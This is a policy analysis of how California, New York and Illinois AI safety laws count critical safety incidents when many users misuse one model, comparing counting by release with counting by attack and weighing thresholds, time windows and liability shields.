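California's whistleblower rules define a critical safety incident more broadly than its reporting rules do, and include theft of a model's weights that results only in property damage. Suppose a thief steals the weights of an unreleased model and 200 buyers use copies to steal $8 million each. The theft of the weights would be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules, whether the buyers' crimes count as one incident or many. Under the reporting rules, the developer would still have to ask whether the combined $1.6 billion arose from a single incident.

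These triggers could change, but California's yearly review of definitions doesn't have to cover them or "catastrophic risk". New York's office, by contrast, must publish yearly reports from 1 January 2028 that include any recommended updates to the act. It can also consider additional reporting requirements of its own.

### When would a developer prefer one incident?

So far, counting repeated misuse as one incident has usually been worse for the developer because it makes the threshold easier to reach. But when each attack exceeds the threshold on its own, counting the attacks separately is worse.

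In the earlier example, a jailbreak spreads and leads to eight attacks that each kill more than 50 people. On the per-attacker reading, the developer must report eight incidents. If it reports none and each failure is a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $8 million in California. In New York or Illinois, it is $22 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other seven. On the release-as-cause reading, there is one incident and perhaps one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

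A single count could also mean fewer compulsory reports. Once the developer had reported the first attack, the second would be new information about the same incident. Under all three acts, a developer "may" file an amended report in that situation, so reporting the second attack might be optional. The developer would still have to warn the authorities within 24 hours if it discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The states' yearly reports, which combine anonymised information about critical safety incidents, could also show what the public would see as eight attacks as one incident.

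The incentive to argue for a single count would be even stronger under a liability shield, a law that protects companies from paying for certain harms. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, quotes a *Wired* report that OpenAI supported such a law in Illinois, SB 3444. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). SB 3444 is separate from SB 315, the safety law that the governor signed in July.

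The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as introduced, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. A frontier model must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through criminal conduct with no meaningful human intervention.

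The developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for the protection, it would normally also have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before the release and publish a transparency report. The bill offers some alternatives, including an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate the developer's models.

If the 200 thefts count together, the $1.6 billion of damage is critical harm and the shield could apply. If they count separately, each $8 million theft is far too small to be critical harm and the victims could sue, although they would still have to prove that the developer was legally responsible. The developer would therefore want a court to add the losses together under SB 3444 but count them separately under SB 315.

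These positions could be consistent because the two texts differ. SB 3444 doesn't contain the words "single incident" and connects the damage to the model instead, which makes it easier to add the losses together, as it was for most crimes by a model under California's SB 1047. The victims could answer that each theft was a separate piece of criminal "conduct" by the model, so each is either its own critical harm or none at all.

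If the losses were added together, the developer could be better off if one more person misused its model. With 124 thefts, the total would be $992 million and the shield would not apply. The 125th would bring the total to exactly $1 billion, which is enough because the bill requires "at least" that amount. The bill has no rule for victims who sued before the 125th theft, so a court would have to decide whether they could keep money the developer had already paid them.

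The safety protocol must explain how the developer tests for and reduces the risk of critical harm. A developer that hoped to protect itself in court by combining the losses would therefore have trouble explaining why its protocol had considered only one attacker at a time.

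## Which way of counting better serves the purpose of these laws?

A legislature that replaced the phrase "single incident" would have to decide what developers should count, which depends partly on what these laws are for. An Assembly floor analysis of SB 53, published by the California Legislature (2025), describes incident reporting as a way to ensure that "severe or high-risk events" get timely attention. The bill's supporters also wanted the state to gather more evidence about AI risks. A good counting rule would therefore alert the state to serious dangers early, without burying them under reports of harm that any popular product would cause.

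### Arguments for counting by release

If these laws are about the scale of harm, a $1.6 billion loss should count the same whether one thief or 200 caused it. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, takes roughly this view. It would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful. It would cover 100 or more deaths, either from a single event or from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any 12 months. It would also cover more than $1 billion in property damage over any 12 months. For deaths, the bill goes further than the release-as-cause reading because it adds together harm from all of a developer's models.

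One reply is that a sudden disaster can be worse than the same losses spread over time. A city's hospitals could probably treat sixty poisoning victims over five years, but perhaps not in one night. However, sixty strangers attacking on the same night would overwhelm the hospitals just as badly as one organised group. This is therefore a reason to consider how close together the attacks are, but it gives little reason to consider how many people carried them out.

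*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies harm that "exists only in aggregate" as systemic, meaning that it arises in wider systems such as markets and institutions. A general loss of trust in online banking might be an example. Counting by attack would miss such harm, but it would capture the 200 thefts, because each victim has lost $8 million and can report it.

Supporters of counting by release can also argue that the developer controls whether to release the model and with what safeguards, even though it doesn't choose the thieves' targets. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) argues that developers have "exclusive control" over how they design their models. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, recommends that the costs of harm fall on those who are responsible and most able to prevent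 it. But these arguments are about who should be responsible, and a law can make a developer responsible without treating all the harm as one incident. A carmaker, for example, may have to recall cars with faulty brakes even though each crash is a separate incident.

As the Agent Orange case suggested, a developer that runs a model on its own servers also keeps some control after the release. A total of all losses since the release doesn't show how well the developer used that control. A developer that fixed every weakness within a day and one that ignored the same weakness for a year could both reach $1.6 billion in losses.

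A better argument is that attacks exploiting the same weakness tend to rise and fall together, as the earlier calculation with 400 people showed. One fix could prevent many of them, so the state can learn something useful from their combined harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, make a detailed case for adding up such harm and object that SB 53 has no provision for it. Under their framework for deciding when an incident needs an international response, assessors check whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period. If it does, they judge the severity of the whole group.

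The researchers applied the framework to ten cases. In one, thousands of uncoordinated users had Grok, xAI's chatbot, make sexual images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Each image alone would have fallen below the framework's threshold for severe harm, but together they qualified for an international response.

This was a limited test because the researchers were applying their own framework. They report that even the combined images did not reach the required level in any category of harm on their numerical scale, so the result seems to have depended partly on judgement. In any case, the framework groups incidents by cause, not by release.

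The last argument concerns open-weight models, which nobody can take back after publication. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) expect that publishing a model's weights can lead to more harm than offering public access through the developer's servers. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress adjust developers' duties based on whether a harm can be contained and remedied. On that principle, a developer that can't stop later misuse should consider all of it before publishing.

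That is a good reason to assess a model carefully before publishing it, but a weaker reason to add up the losses afterwards. The developer can't repair other people's copies and may never hear about the thefts, although a report could still help the state warn potential victims. The argument also doesn't apply to models that run on a developer's own servers, yet the release-as-cause reading treats them the same way.

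Even Tsalidis limits liability for open-weight models to harm within five years of release, and the harm must first qualify as catastrophic. If the 200 users misused an open-weight model over ten years, with 20 of them doing so each year, they would cause $160 million of damage in any 12 months. This would not qualify as catastrophic under the bill, even though the total would be $1.6 billion.

### Arguments for counting by attack

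The main objection to adding up all misuse is that almost any general-purpose product, including phones, cars and email, will contribute to $1 billion of harm if enough people use it. Suppose a model has 200 million users, and one in every million uses it to steal $8 million. The thefts total $1.6 billion. A second model is five times as dangerous, with one in every 200,000 users stealing that amount, but it has only 20 million users, so the thefts total $800 million. Adding up all misuse would therefore put only the safer model over the $1 billion threshold.

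Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to one of the most advanced models could add $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year worldwide, about 73 per cent of it from common attacks such as phishing. At a steady rate, the harm would pass $1 billion in less than a week.

The researchers chose many of the inputs and describe the calculation as illustrative. They also note that most of the attacks would individually fall far short of SB 53's threshold. Many would involve too much human direction to be on the statutory list, but even 2 per cent of the estimate would be about $1.36 billion a year.

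A supporter of counting by release could reply that a popular model does expose the public to more danger. The laws also don't ban models that pose a catastrophic risk, so passing the threshold mostly means more disclosure. But if almost every popular model poses a catastrophic risk, the public learns little from being told that a particular one does. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that if continuous harms, such as psychological harm to chatbot users, always meet the conditions for an international response, those conditions become meaningless.

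Developers could also complain that they can't tell in advance when the total will pass the threshold. Trade groups made related complaints about drafts of SB 53 in 2025. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, wrote that a model's material contribution to harm "may be indeterminable" and that the draft gave developers no measurable threshold for assessing a model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching", according to the California Legislature's analysis. The group feared that companies could be investigated for what a model might enable instead of what it had done. Neither objection was about the number of incidents, and both would apply however a court counted them.

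Many small thefts may be easier to predict than one enormous theft, just as an insurer can predict next year's car accidents better than the next earthquake. If a developer correctly expects 200 independent thefts a year, the number will usually be between about 170 and 230, with losses between $1.36 billion and $1.84 billion. The forecast is much less reliable if one jailbreak could spread to many users.

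The harder problem is that developers often can't see the harm that misuse causes after release, as the discussion of reporting deadlines showed and Gomez and colleagues also note. This is a problem for both ways of counting, but a single theft of $1 billion would probably be in the news, while 200 smaller thefts might not be.

Another argument for counting by attack is that each thief is responsible for his own crime. CalChamber complained in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) that SB 1047 would have made some developers "guarantee" that their models would never cause certain harms. At the other extreme, Tsalidis's bill attributes every catastrophic harm caused by an AI model to the people who "designed, trained, and released it", which leaves out the thieves in the 200-user case.

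Reporting harm doesn't mean accepting blame for it, just as a doctor who reports a case of measles isn't admitting fault. Gomez and colleagues left attackers' intentions out of their criteria, partly because assessors rarely know those intentions early on. They cite international health rules, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The thieves' responsibility matters more under a law like Tsalidis's, which would make developers pay.

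Ordinary law already covers smaller harms. Each victim can go to the police, sue the thief and perhaps sue the developer. Arnold (2023), in a statement to US senators for the Legal Priorities Project, agreed that existing law would work well in some respects but argued that it "will under-deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI". The Future of Life Institute says courts are unsure whether AI models are products, so it is harder for victims to know whether they can use product liability law. Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* reports that a proposed federal law, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn.

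Even if that law passed, a court hearing one victim's case over an $8 million theft might never learn about the other 199 thefts. Ordinary law is therefore a poor way to detect a pattern, although it can compensate victims.

### Can limits answer the popularity objection?

A legislature could add separate harms together but restrict which ones count. It could count only harms within a time window, only harms involving the same identified weakness, or only the harm the model added. The table applies each restriction to a version of the 200-user case. The last column assumes that doubling the number of users would double every kind of misuse.

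| Limit | Assumption about the 200 thefts | Losses that count | Losses that count with twice as many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Any 12 months | The thefts happen at a steady rate over two years | $800 million | $1.6 billion |
| Shared weakness | 110 thieves exploit one weakness and the rest use different methods | $880 million | $1.76 billion |
| Added harm only | Each thief would have stolen $4 million without the model | $800 million | $1.6 billion |

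Each limit brings the losses below the threshold in the original case, but doubling the number of users brings them above it again.

**A time window** stops a model's losses from slowly adding up to a large total over many years. It doesn't help much with a model that is popular now, because losses per year still depend on the number of users. If the estimate from Anterola and colleagues were right, a model could pass $1 billion within any window longer than a week. The choice of window is also somewhat arbitrary. In the two-year example, a 12-month window would count $800 million and an 18-month window would count $1.2 billion.

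Counting misuses as one incident when they exploit **a shared weakness** is a better answer. Even a very popular model might never pass the threshold if criminals all use different methods, and when many of them exploit the same weakness, the developer has something specific to fix. The losses from that weakness still grow with the number of users, but this seems reasonable, since leaving a weakness unfixed in a popular model puts more people at risk.

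It is hard to decide what counts as a weakness. Gomez and colleagues allow the root cause that incidents share to be technical, capability-related or contextual. If a model's general skill at hacking were a root cause, it could connect nearly every cyberattack involving the model, and the popularity objection would apply again. The legislature could avoid this by requiring incidents to share a specific flaw, such as one jailbreak or a broken filter. It would also need to include flaws that the developer should have found, because otherwise a developer could keep its totals low by not investigating.

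Open-weight models make this harder because neither way of treating their easily removed safeguards is very satisfying. Counting the ease of removal as a shared weakness would connect much of the misuse of every open-weight model, but not counting it would keep many attacks separate when they use the models that developers control least.

Counting only added harm seems fair, because a developer shouldn't have to answer for thefts that would have happened anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that similarly considers only "net new" catastrophic outcomes, meaning those that nobody could achieve in the same way with existing tools.

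But a popular model can add a lot of harm. The $67.9 billion estimate counts only harm beyond what Anterola and colleagues would expect without AI. Even if AI defences prevented 75 per cent of the added harm from common attacks, about $30.7 billion would remain. The estimate starts from a figure of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

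The legislature would also have to decide what "without the model" means. If all 200 thieves could have used a competitor's equally capable model, each developer could say that its own model had added nothing. The harm would then go uncounted, even if none of the thieves could have stolen anything without AI. A rule about added harm should therefore compare the actual harm with the harm that would have occurred if neither the model nor similar models existed, much as SB 53's exclusion for public information disregards competitors' chatbots.

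Using all three limits would make the total more meaningful but harder to calculate. Suppose that 150 of the users exploit the same jailbreak, 140 of them within 12 months, and that each of those 140 steals $7 million more than he would have without the model. The total is $980 million. Three more such thefts would push it past the threshold, and so would a slightly higher estimate of the added harm, which the developer would be guessing at.

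### Would a different trigger work better?

Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, much as banks monitor their fraud losses. Suppose thieves use a model to commit five thefts a month for ten months. A jailbreak then spreads, and they commit 150 in the next two months. Two weeks after the jump, total losses would be about $700 million, and the change would already be obvious. The total would pass $1 billion about two weeks later.

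This approach depends less on a model's popularity because it compares the model with its own history. But it wouldn't help with a model that was dangerous from the start, and the researchers accept that there is still too little data on AI incidents to set reliable baselines.

Lowering the threshold would be simpler than settling how to count incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, notes that US bills use high thresholds for deaths and damage, while the EU covers a broader set of harms. If SB 53's property threshold were $5 million, the developer would have to report each $8 million theft it discovered, and whether the thefts counted as one incident or many would matter much less.

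The threshold would still have to cover the right kind of harm. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, "property" in the EU's reporting rule for AI systems seems to mean physical objects. If so, even a very low threshold might not cover stolen money.

If the legislature kept the $1 billion threshold, the best rule would probably be to count attacks separately unless they exploited the same specific weakness within about a year. This rule would cover some dangerous patterns that the per-attacker reading leaves out, without treating every popular model as a catastrophic risk. A developer should still estimate total harm from all users before release, particularly for an open-weight model, but that estimate doesn't need to determine when the developer reports an incident.

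A better way of counting incidents would not make developers act on what they found. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard partly because it doesn't require a company to reduce catastrophic risks it identifies. The group doesn't discuss how to count incidents, but it wants any federal law to let an agency change which incidents companies must report. An agency with that power could start with a one-year window for attacks that share a weakness, and shorten it if developers sent too many reports of little value.
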